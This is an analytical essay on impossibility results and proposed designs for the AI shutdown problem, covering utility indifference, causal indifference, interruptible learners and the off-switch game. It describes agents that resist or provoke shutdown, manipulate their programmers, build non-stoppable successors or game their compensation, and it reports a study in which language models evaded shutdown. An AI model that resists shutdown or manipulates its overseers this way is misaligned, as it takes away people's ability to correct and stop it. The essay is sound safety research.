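# Cascades of impossibility results in the theory of agents

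## What a cascade of impossibility results is

A cascade of impossibility results is a sequence in which researchers prove that a set of desirable properties cannot hold together, get around the proof by relaxing one of the properties, and then run into a new proof or counterexample that defeats the workaround. The pattern recurs in the theory of idealized agents, which studies simplified mathematical models of a decision-maker with a goal. Much of this theory concerns the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down on command, does not try to cause or prevent the command, and otherwise does its task well. Theorists have proposed a series of designs, and critics have repeatedly found problems with them.

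An impossibility result is a proof that a stated list of conditions cannot all hold together. Physicists call it a no-go theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of such theorems in quantum physics, describes them as arguments that a set of assumptions is incompatible with a theory's predictions, so physicists must abandon at least one assumption. The proof does not determine which one. Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021) lists among the ingredients of such a proof a goal, some assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent the assumptions, and the framework used for the derivation. For an agent that should stop on command, the goal is the stopping, the assumptions concern what the agent believes and cares about, and the mathematical structure may be a single numerical score for every outcome. A theorist can give up any of these.

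An escape is a proposal that drops, weakens or replaces one condition of an impossibility result so that the rest can hold. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the conditions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one setting fails to open the lock, and people are free to turn the dials. A cascade is a sequence of steps, called links, in which an escape follows an impossibility result, and a new impossibility result or counterexample follows the escape.

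In outline, a cascade begins when someone proves that no agent can satisfy conditions A, B and C together. A second theorist replaces C with C', a weaker condition that every agent satisfying C also satisfies, and finds agents that satisfy A, B and C'. A third theorist then notices that all of those agents lack D, a property so ordinary that nobody had written it down, and proves that A, B, C' and D are inconsistent. The original proof didn't need D, because A, B and C were already inconsistent without it. Theorists can then give up A, B or D, or look for a condition weaker than C'.

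Voting theory has a real example. Kenneth Arrow asked for a rule that turns voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. He required that society prefer X to Y if every voter does, that society's ranking of X and Y depend only on how voters rank those two, that no single voter dictate the outcome, and that every ranking be complete, meaning it compares every pair of options. Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions for every possible set of voters' rankings. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) notes that the theorem no longer applies if rankings may be incomplete. Society could then rank X above Y only when every voter does, and leave all other pairs unranked.

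If two voters have opposite rankings, however, such a society ranks nothing and so has no best option. *Graph Aggregation* reports the next result, a 2009 theorem by Pini and colleagues, which shows that if the rankings may have gaps but must still have a top or a bottom, the only rules left are dictatorships. Here D is the requirement of a top or a bottom. Nobody had needed to state it, because a complete ranking of finitely many options always has both, and nobody noticed that dropping completeness also dropped D. Dardashti warns more generally that a weakened assumption avoids the theorem that prompted the weakening but may still conflict with the next one.

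Clashes between attractive conditions are not rare. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Endriss (2014) studied a related problem, how to extend a ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets of objects. They used a logic solver to search for inconsistent combinations of 20 familiar principles and found 84 impossibility theorems, some of them new.

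### Theorems, counterexamples and informal objections

A theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, including agents that nobody has designed yet. No other kind of link in a cascade is as general, but the theorem does not cover an agent that breaks even one condition, however similar it is to agents that meet them all. Readers easily overlook this limit. Elliott Thornley's first shutdown theorem, for instance, covers agents that meet six conditions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on how to halt AI systems, takes the results in this area to show that nobody can assure a stop from inside the agent, which is more than anyone has proved. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) argues that an agent that respects human wishes would probably break one of Thornley's conditions once people have asked it to stop, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

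Some theorems are narrower than they sound. A theorem that assumes the agent uses a particular formula covers only agents that use that formula. Other theorems show only that no single method works in every case. For example, no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it eventually halts, but people can still pick particular programs that do, as Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* points out. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys several dozen such claims and finds that certain theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. Its table lists "uninterruptibility", the claim closest to the shutdown problem, as unproven except under limited assumptions.

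A counterexample to a proposal is a worked case in which a particular design does something it should not. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper that gave the shutdown problem its standard form, describes a coin toss in which an agent of one design would build a small arm to press its own shutdown button whenever the coin landed tails. Anyone can check such a case with a few lines of arithmetic, and it proves that the design fails. It does not prove that similar designs fail, since changing one term may fix the fault. Sometimes a theorist finds the feature that caused the failure and proves that every design with that feature fails in the same way, which turns the counterexample into a theorem that covers many more designs.

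Informal objections give a reason to expect failure without a proof or a worked case. Soares and colleagues, for example, object to fining an agent for deceiving its programmers. The agent would still gain from misleading them, so it would look for ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the official definition of deception. Such an objection can apply to a whole family of designs at once, often long before anyone can prove anything. But its premises are loose, and a design can escape it by violating an unstated premise without anyone noticing, so strictly it rules out no design. Calling a problem "patch-resistant" doesn't strictly rule out any design either. Arbital's *Patch resistance* explains the term as the expectation that simple fixes will fail and the difficulty will reappear somewhere else. It adds that calling a problem patch-resistant does not mean calling it unsolvable.

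### Expected utility, incentives and complete preferences

Most of the agents in these cascades are expected utility maximizers. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of the 2015 paper, gives an example with money. A gamble pays $100 if a die comes up six and $10 otherwise, so its expected value is 1/6 × 100 + 5/6 × 10 = $25. If a fair coin replaces the die, the expected value rises to 1/2 × 100 + 1/2 × 10 = $55.

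An agent has an incentive to do something when doing it raises the agent's expected utility. If an event has probability p, and the agent's utility is u if it happens and v if it does not, the expected utility is pu + (1 − p)v. Raising the probability by d adds d(u − v), so the agent will accept any certain loss of utility smaller than d(u − v) for that increase. The gambler with the fair coin should accept a cut in the top prize from $100 to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to 75%, because 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = $70, which is more than $55.

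Now suppose both sides of the coin pay $100, so the difference u − v is zero and tilting the odds is worth nothing. If the casino offers to bias the coin 75 to 25 towards heads but cut the prize for tails to $90, the expected value drops from $100 to $97.50, and the gambler should refuse. An obvious first idea for getting an agent to leave the probability of some event alone, such as the press of a button, is therefore to give the agent the same score whether or not the event happens.

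An expected utility maximizer also has complete preferences. It scores every option with a number, so for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and if it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option breaks the tie. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone torn between two careers will usually still be torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary, which means they were not indifferent and their ranking has a gap. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (Bonatti, Faella and Sauro, 2014) observes that the classical theory allows only three judgments about a pair of options (better, worse, indifferent) and argues that incomplete preferences can describe people better when a choice mixes many attributes and they have only a vague idea of the trade-offs. An agent with such gaps cannot be maximizing a single numerical score, so dropping completeness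 is a bigger change than adjusting a term in the agent's formula. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is one of several works that propose dropping it.

### Successors, and the default reason to resist shutdown

A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or turns into by changing its own code. Building and self-modification raise the same question because in both cases the present agent uses its current goals and reasoning to decide what kind of agent will act later. An agent that obeys a shutdown command may write software that ignores it, so Soares and colleagues want a corrigible agent, one that cooperates with correction, to create only corrigible agents. An agent also has to judge whether its successor's reasoning is sound before trusting it with anything.

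Many agents have a reason to resist shutdown even if they don't fear death, because shutdown would make them less likely to achieve their goals. Suppose an agent's only goal is to sort as many parcels as it can. It expects to sort 100 if it runs all day and 10 if its owner stops it early, and it thinks the two are equally likely, so its expected total is 55. If it disables the off switch, it loses the time it would take to sort five parcels, but its owner can no longer stop it early, so its expected total rises to 95.

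The agent has the same kind of reason to resist being altered. If the owner plans to reprogram it to sort letters, the agent counts the parcels in that future, finds almost none, and has a reason to prevent the change. Soares and colleagues stress that understanding the programmers' intentions does not help, because the agent may know they meant it to have a different goal and still rate every future by the goal it has. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Self-preservation is a standard example, and Stephen Omohundro had earlier said much the same about an agent protecting its own goals.

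Thorstad disputes how many agents have an incentive to avoid being stopped. He argues that an agent may have several goals, and that self-preservation can serve one while damaging another, such as respect for what people want, so the outcome depends on how the agent weighs them. He also points out that a request to stop gives an agent reason to suspect that continuing would do harm. Both points seem right, but neither changes the parcel calculation. Any agent that expects to score more by running than by stopping has that incentive. It remains open whether the agents people actually build will expect this, and the instrumental convergence thesis is an informal argument that they will.

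Experiments have not settled the question either. Thorstad examines a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were told to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains at least part of the effect. The study also tested only one task, with nothing important at stake.

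### Two readings of a cascade

Theorists can take a long cascade as evidence of a deep obstruction or of an immature formalism. A deep obstruction is a conflict between the desired properties themselves, so it will return in every adequate formalism. An immature formalism models agents using assumptions that cause the failures, so a better model would remove them. Soares and colleagues touched on both possibilities in 2015. They thought it quite likely that the eventual framework would look nothing like theirs, and they expected the default incentive to deceive or manipulate programmers to be hard to remove in any framework.

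Several cascades in the theory of agents are long enough to examine link by link. One starts from utility indifference, which adds a compensating term to the agent's utility so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. Three other changes to the agent's goal were each followed by a separate impossibility result. Another cascade begins with general theorems about shutdown and moves to agents with incomplete preferences. The last concerns an agent's trust in its successors, first when it requires proof that a successor is safe and then when it accepts less than proof. Older cascades in other fields, whose outcomes are known, provide a comparison. Some of the cascades about agents are still growing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to convert any goal into one that accepts shutdown, and claims to meet four of the five conditions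 from the 2015 paper, with an extension to cover the fifth, the obedience of successors.

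## Utility indifference and the incentives it creates

Utility indifference, the attempt to make an agent expect the same score whether or not its shutdown button is pressed, goes back to a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong. The Arbital article *Utility indifference*, which collects the proposals and their faults, calls that report the first technical proposal for solving the shutdown problem.

### The 2015 model

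Soares and colleagues reduce the shutdown problem to three steps. The agent takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes what they did. The agent then takes a second action, a₂, which may be to shut down. The agent knows how likely a press is after each a₁, and when it chooses a₁ it takes into account how it will later choose a₂.

The programmers have two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is their first attempt to write down what they want from the agent, and they don't trust it, which is why they want a button. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down properly. Soares and colleagues admit that U_S is itself hard to write. An agent halfway through a construction project might endanger people if it let go of its cranes the moment it received the signal. The model assumes that U_S exists and asks how to combine it with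 U_N in one utility function, U, that meets five requirements, or desiderata:

- Obedience: U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
- No prevention: U gives it no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- No provocation: U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
- Successors: U gives it an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
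- Competence: otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept some loss to prevent a press if c is too low (Theorem 1) and to cause one if c is too high (Theorem 2).

Suppose that under the default action there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button, and the agent scores 10 if they don't. The agent can also give up 1 point to manipulate them, either by talking them out of pressing, which cuts the chance to 10%, or by provoking them into it, which raises the chance to 90%.

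| First action | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 50% | 5 + 0.5c |
| Talk them out of it | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke them | 9 | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Talking the programmers out of it beats the default when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, that is, when c < 7.75. Provoking them beats the default when c > 10.25. Between those values, the agent leaves them alone.

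The same algebra proves both theorems. Let q be the chance that nobody presses after the default action, χ the score the agent gives up by manipulating, v the score it has left, and δ the amount by which manipulation changes the probability of a press. The agent resists a press when c < v − qχ/δ and seeks one when c > v + qχ/δ. In the example, v is 9 and qχ/δ is 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 1.25, so the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25. The theorems state only that both thresholds exist, which is true whenever manipulation changes the probability at all.

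The less utility the agent loses by manipulating people, the narrower the safe range for c. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025, and if it loses nothing, only c = 10 is safe. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to manipulate people that lose it less utility, so the range is narrowest for the agents whose safety matters most.

Neither theorem shows that every fixed reward fails, since c = 10 works here however little manipulation lowers the score. But the right value of c changes with the scores available to the agent. Suppose the programmers set c to 10 and the agent then has a windfall, so that the default action scores 20 and manipulation 19. Leaving the programmers alone is now worth 15, and talking them out of a press is worth 18.1. If instead a setback cuts the scores to 4 and 3, leaving them alone is worth 7 and provoking a press is worth 9.3.

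Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same sensitivity to exact reward values in a simulation. An agent with perfect foresight runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until the public presses a button to stop petrol production, and loses it 2 points afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. The agent can also give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press. Given any lobbying power, it lobbied for delay. Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At exactly 2 points the lobbying stopped, at 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Someone has to find that figure before the agent starts, because if people choose it when they press the button, the agent can lobby over the figure.

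### Armstrong's compensating term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already proposed a formula that avoids the need to find the figure by hand. The paper describes an AI rigged with explosives and a person in a nearby room ready to detonate them at the first sign of betrayal. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it values its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful betrayal. Nobody would know how highly it valued betrayal, so the formula has to make the two values equal.

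Take an event X that may or may not happen, and group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let E₁ be the worlds in a group where X happens and E₀ the worlds where it doesn't, and let U(E) be the probability-weighted average utility of the worlds in E. If u is the AI's original utility, Armstrong keeps u in E₀ and replaces it in E₁ with

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Subtracting U(E₁) brings the average utility in E₁ to zero, and adding U(E₀) raises it to the average in E₀, so the AI has no preference about whether X happens. The utility of every world in E₁ shifts by the same amount, so the AI ranks those worlds as it did before. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement as the trigger, partly to keep the probability of X constant. He also noted that the formula breaks down if the AI learns that X is certain, because U(E₀) is then an average over no worlds, which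 is zero divided by zero. He warned that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care.

Soares and colleagues adapted the idea to a button that people press. Their U equals U_N if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does, where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the normal utility the agent expects after action a₁, given that nobody presses the button. The first part of f compensates the agent for what it loses by being shut down. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, so it has no reason to want one.

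Theorem 3 shows that U meets the obedience requirement. After a press, a₁ is in the past, so f(a₁) is a constant and can't affect the choice of a₂. The agent therefore chooses as if it cared only about U_S.

Theorem 4 shows that the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. If nobody presses, it expects E[U_N | no press; a₁]. If somebody does, it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁), which equals the same amount because the U_S terms cancel. So the value of a₁ is E[U_N | no press; a₁] however likely a press is. In the worked case, the default action is now worth 10 and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9.

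Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_N and is sure that nobody will press it. Soares and colleagues accept this behaviour as one reading of the competence requirement, but both of the design's failures come from it.

### Managing the news

Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points of U_N on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, the coin and the button are independent, and it expects 5 points. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the compensation for a press rises to 10. On tails the agent shuts down but still receives 10 points, so it prefers to build the arm.

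The coin still lands tails half the time. But the agent ignores the worlds in which the button is pressed, so tying the press to bad luck removes the bad luck from its calculation. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of it would be. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory as an irrational policy of managing the news.

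The arm is harmless, but the same incentive can produce much worse behaviour. An agent that cannot reach its own button may commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers will press the button for it. If the programmers tend to shut the agent down when things go very well by the standards of U_N, which they don't trust, the agent also has a reason to change that tendency.

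### Why the agent doesn't keep its successors stoppable

Theorem 6 concerns an agent that writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that software which stops safely on command takes a little extra work, so the project scores 99 on U_N with it and 100 with software that ignores the command. If someone presses the button, machines that stop score 0 on U_S and machines that carry on score −1,000. The compensation f is 99 − 0 = 99 for the safe software and 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 for the unsafe software, so after a press the agent ends up with 0 + 99 = 99 if it wrote the safe software and −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 if it wrote the unsafe software.

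The unsafe software scores one point higher whether or not anyone presses the button. Making the accident a million times worse would not change this, because the compensation would grow by the same amount. By the theorem, an agent with this U always prefers the option with the higher normal utility, however small the advantage and however badly that option scores under U_S. The same holds for rewriting its own code, so it would remove its shutdown behaviour to avoid a trivial inconvenience.

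Arbital reports a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein against using Armstrong's kind of offset in an agent that acts many times. If the agent expects the offset to be recalculated over time, any damage it does to its future shutdown performance increases the offset it will receive. If it sticks to today's offset, it disapproves of its future selves, which will use a different one.

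### Fixed weights and causal reasoning

One repair gives a button press a fixed weight, whatever its real probability. In Arbital's version, the agent maximizes 0.75 × E[U_N | no press; a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | press; a]. Because the weights are fixed, the agent has no direct reason to change the chance of a press, and U_S affects its choices even before anyone presses the button. In the building-site example, safe software scores 0.75 × 99 = 74.25 and unsafe software scores 75 − 250 = −175, so the agent writes the safe software.

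But the agent still considers only worlds without a press when it calculates U_N, so it still manages the news. Arbital's example is an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. None of the worlds without a press now contains an impact, and the agent acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. It would also buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning.

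Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that keeps the weight equal to the real chance of a press. The agent treats that chance as fixed at some number, q, and may choose an action only if it is the best one given q and makes the real chance equal to q. According to Arbital, there is probably no such action in the asteroid example. If q is 10%, the best plan is to press the button if the asteroid hits, which makes the real chance 99%. If q is 99%, the best plan is to press it if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1%. At 1%, the first plan is best again, so the agent never settles on a plan.

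Olah and Taylor's actual proposal changed the meaning of "if nobody presses". Up to this point the agent has conditioned on there being no press, which means picking out the worlds where nobody presses, and once there is an arm those are the worlds where the coin landed heads. The alternative is to intervene, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent takes the world as it is, sets the button to "unpressed" by fiat, and leaves alone everything that the button doesn't cause. The coin is then still fair and the arm is worth nothing. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an agent of this type causally indifferent. It maximizes

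E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)],

where "do" marks an intervention. They prove that, under conditions discussed below, such an agent obeys shutdown instructions and doesn't build successors that ignore them.

According to Arbital, this agent will probably also misbehave, because it ignores the real connection between the button and the rest of the world and so gives the actual world little or no probability. Readers who discussed the 2015 paper online found an example. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and a stranger offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 point of normal utility now and gets 2 back if the button reads "unpressed". The agent accepts because the deal gains a point in the imagined world where the button is set to "unpressed", but in the real world it loses a point every time. The deal exploits the agent only if getting the points back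 depends on the signal that the agent's calculation sets by fiat. If it depends on whether a person reaches for the button, the agent can predict that it won't get the points back.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead asked which existing reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, already ignore interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it ends up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. The chance that an interruption takes effect may approach certainty over time, but early on it has to leave the learner enough uninterrupted experience.

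Suppose a robot can earn 10 points by working in one room, where people stop it half the time and it then earns nothing, or 7 points in another room, where nobody stops it. The algorithm Sarsa values the first room by what actually happens in it, which averages 5 points, so the robot learns to work in the second room and so avoids interruption. Q-learning values a room by the best action available there, so it still values the first room at 10 and the robot keeps working there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which the agent can step on a button that disables the interruption. It reports Orseau and Armstrong's result that algorithms like Q-learning are safely interruptible if an interruption overrides the agent's action, while algorithms like Sarsa are not, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

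These theorems cover only agents that can't modify themselves. Arbital objects that Q-learning is safe because it assumes it will always take the best action, so it can't represent being stopped. An agent that understood its situation well enough to foresee a shutdown would presumably not make this assumption, and the result would no longer apply. Some journalists reported the work as a general solution to the off-switch problem, but as far as Arbital knows, neither researcher claimed this.

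### Compensation at the moment of the press

The compensation in the 2015 formula depends only on the agent's first action. Later designs calculate it when the goal changes, using everything the agent knows by then.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates several such methods with a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people it judges to be adults, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. It guesses ages correctly two-thirds of the time, inspectors check 1% of the people it deals with, and it loses a point when they find a mistake. It earns about 0.5 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, but 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, because it can sell more drinks.

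One fix is to make the drinks reward depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can't influence that, so it goes back to giving wristbands to people it believes to be adults. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this doesn't work if people want the event to give them actual control over the agent. The reward would depend on the hypothetical wristband instead of the real one, and a shutdown button built this way would have no effect.

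Their method for switching an agent from one reward, R, to another, R′, keeps the real event. At the switch, the agent receives a correction equal to the most it could still have expected from R, minus what it now expects from R′. They prove (Theorem 17) that the agent acts optimally for R until the switch and optimally for R′ afterwards. The theorem covers a switch at a set time, but the same correction can be applied to a button. In the example of the coin and the arm, when the arm presses the button, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails. It could have expected nothing more from R, so it receives no compensation, and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

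Armstrong and O'Rourke also admit that the correction isn't stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it from its own code. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, so that the agent loses a little by deleting the correction. This does no harm if the switch happens at a set time. But if a button triggers the switch, the agent ends up with slightly more value after a press than without one (or slightly less, if the value of R′ is negative), so it again has a small incentive to interfere with the button.

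Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the balance itself when the button is pressed, and uses this to build a safety layer that can be added to any utility maximizer. He claims that the resulting agents meet all five requirements of the 2015 paper and have an incentive to protect the key parts of the layer. His proof covers a large set of universes that he calls non-hostile. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the safety features.

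Carey and Everitt list Holtman's design among the indifference methods and say that no algorithm so far meets all of the 2015 criteria. This conflicts with Holtman's claim less than it seems to, because Carey and Everitt use the 2015 paper's informal definition, which also requires the agent not to deceive people and to repair broken safety measures. Holtman's proof doesn't contradict Theorem 6 either, since the theorem concerns a different utility function. More worryingly, Holtman reports that a later paper of his describes an agent that provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than one would like, so meeting the 2015 criteria might not be enough.

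In September 2025 a forum post retold this history and recalled workshops where mathematicians had looked for a solution without finding a really good one. A commenter replied that the narrow problem of switching between two goals had been solved, and gave an example. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left until midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a radio transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device works out how far he is from both places and adjusts his pay so that he expects to earn the same amount as before. If Alice presses the button 100 minutes before midnight, when Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets £70 for reaching the cathedral and £10 in compensation, for the same £80 he would have earned at the bridge.

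Bob has no reason to care about the button, even if the traffic changes on the way, because the device accounts for traffic when it calculates his pay. But the commenter grants that Bob won't spare even a second to prepare for a press. If Bob took a route to the bridge that was a minute longer but passed near the cathedral, the compensation would shrink to match, and he would earn £79 whether or not Alice pressed the button.

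Bob's incentives depend on how much the device compensates him. Suppose his receiver is faulty, and he may walk on to the bridge without hearing about the change. If the device also compensates for that loss, he has no reason to repair the receiver. If it doesn't, he has a reason to repair it, but until he does, he also has a reason to stop Alice from pressing the button. Arbital's definition of the switching problem requires the agent to want to preserve the switch, so on that definition the London example solves only part of the problem.

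### Which failures have a repair

Two of the examples above distinguish the designs well. In the coin toss, a good agent wouldn't build the arm. In the building site example, a good agent would spend one point on software that stops when told to.

| Design | Builds the arm? | Pays for software that stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation based on the first action (2015) | Yes | No |
| Fixed 25% weight on shutdown, by conditioning | Yes | Yes |
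| Compensation calculated at the press | No | No |
| Causal indifference | No | Yes |

The incentive to manage the news can be removed, at least in the model. The coin example is a counterexample to only one way of calculating what would have happened without a button press. Soares and colleagues guessed in 2015 that some form of counterfactual reasoning would fix the problem, and two of the designs in the table support that guess. An agent whose compensation reflects everything it knows also can't gain by choosing when to be shut down, because its current expectation already averages over the news it may get later.

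But the repair works only if there is an answer to what would have happened without a press, even when a press was certain, as it is after the arm sees tails. In that case Armstrong's 2010 formula divides zero by zero, so the designer has to use an intervention or something like it. The repair also depends on when the calculation starts. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which the agent, on reaching the state where someone will press its button, receives what it would expect to earn from there on. Such an agent may still try to avoid reaching that state. If people have to halt a conveyor belt for an hour to get to the button, for example, the agent is never compensated for the lost hour and has a reason to keep them away.

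A repaired agent still plans as if it had the wrong odds. Until someone presses the button, an agent like Bob acts as though nobody ever will, so it will accept a bad bet that pays only if nobody does. Soares and colleagues argued that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure over successors but also makes the agent take bad gambles.

The failure over successors is harder to repair because it follows from the balancing itself. Suppose that after every first action, the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one, and that its utility without a press is U_N. The value of a first action is then the U_N that the agent expects if nobody presses the button. This value doesn't depend on U_S, so the agent won't accept even the smallest loss of U_N for the sake of U_S. This holds whether the design conditions or intervenes to work out what happens without a press.

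Causal indifference avoids the problem by giving up the second condition. The agent gives weight to U_S before anyone has pressed the button, and gives it the same weight whether or not anyone does, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press but will use resources to prepare for one. Before a press, it therefore no longer behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer, which the competence requirement seemed to call for. Soares and colleagues noticed this conflict between the requirements and asked how many resources an agent should spend on keeping itself stoppable. They say there must be a limit, or the agent would waste resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. With equal weights, the causally indifferent agent prepares as carefully for a press that has a one-in-a-million chance as for one that is almost certain. Somebody therefore has to choose the weight, which looks to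 me like an ordinary design decision, although a bad choice could make the agent prepare too little or too much.

Causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt call a person vigilant if they ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better than letting the agent continue. A shutdown button protects people only if the person in charge of it is vigilant, and the proofs for both kinds of indifference assume this. The proof for the original kind also assumes that the actions that are best for U_N leave the agent able to obey, which Theorem 6 shows nobody can count on. The proof for causal indifference instead assumes only that some obedient course of action exists.

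Their counterexample shows what happens when the assumption about vigilance fails. A person is equally likely to want the agent to continue or to stop. The agent can earn some extra reward by manipulating this person, which may lead them not to ask for a shutdown when they want one. Neither kind of agent has any interest in the button, but both manipulate the person for the extra reward, and the person misses a shutdown they needed. On average the person gets a utility of −1/4, when shutting the agent down would have given them 0. Indifference removes the agent's motive to influence whether the button is pressed, but the agent can still influence this as a side effect of pursuing something else.

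Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that requires the agent to obey, to keep the person vigilant, and to make sure that shutting it down does no harm. They prove that it works whenever some course of action meets all three constraints. But the last two constraints refer to the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt point out that programmers who had that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

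## Three other changes to the agent's goal, and the result that met each

Nobody knows how to write down exactly what a person wants. Three proposals respond by changing the agent's goal, without compensating it for a button press. One has the agent serve a person whose wishes it only partly knows. Another makes shutdown the agent's only goal. A third scores safety and the task separately and gives safety far more weight.

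### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action on a person's behalf. The person knows the action's value to them, U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it wants whatever is best for the person. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

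Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Theorem 1 generalizes the example. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the person's decision shows the robot whether U is positive. The 2015 designs could at best make an agent indifferent to its button, whereas this robot has a reason to leave the switch working.

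The robot has no reason to wait if the person's decision carries no information. If the robot were switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and it would rather act.

### Human error and the robot's confidence

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting in the example is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 when e is below 40%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident.

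| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot waits only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case as Corollary 1, which states that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is its best choice only if the person is perfectly rational. They don't think this is always a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

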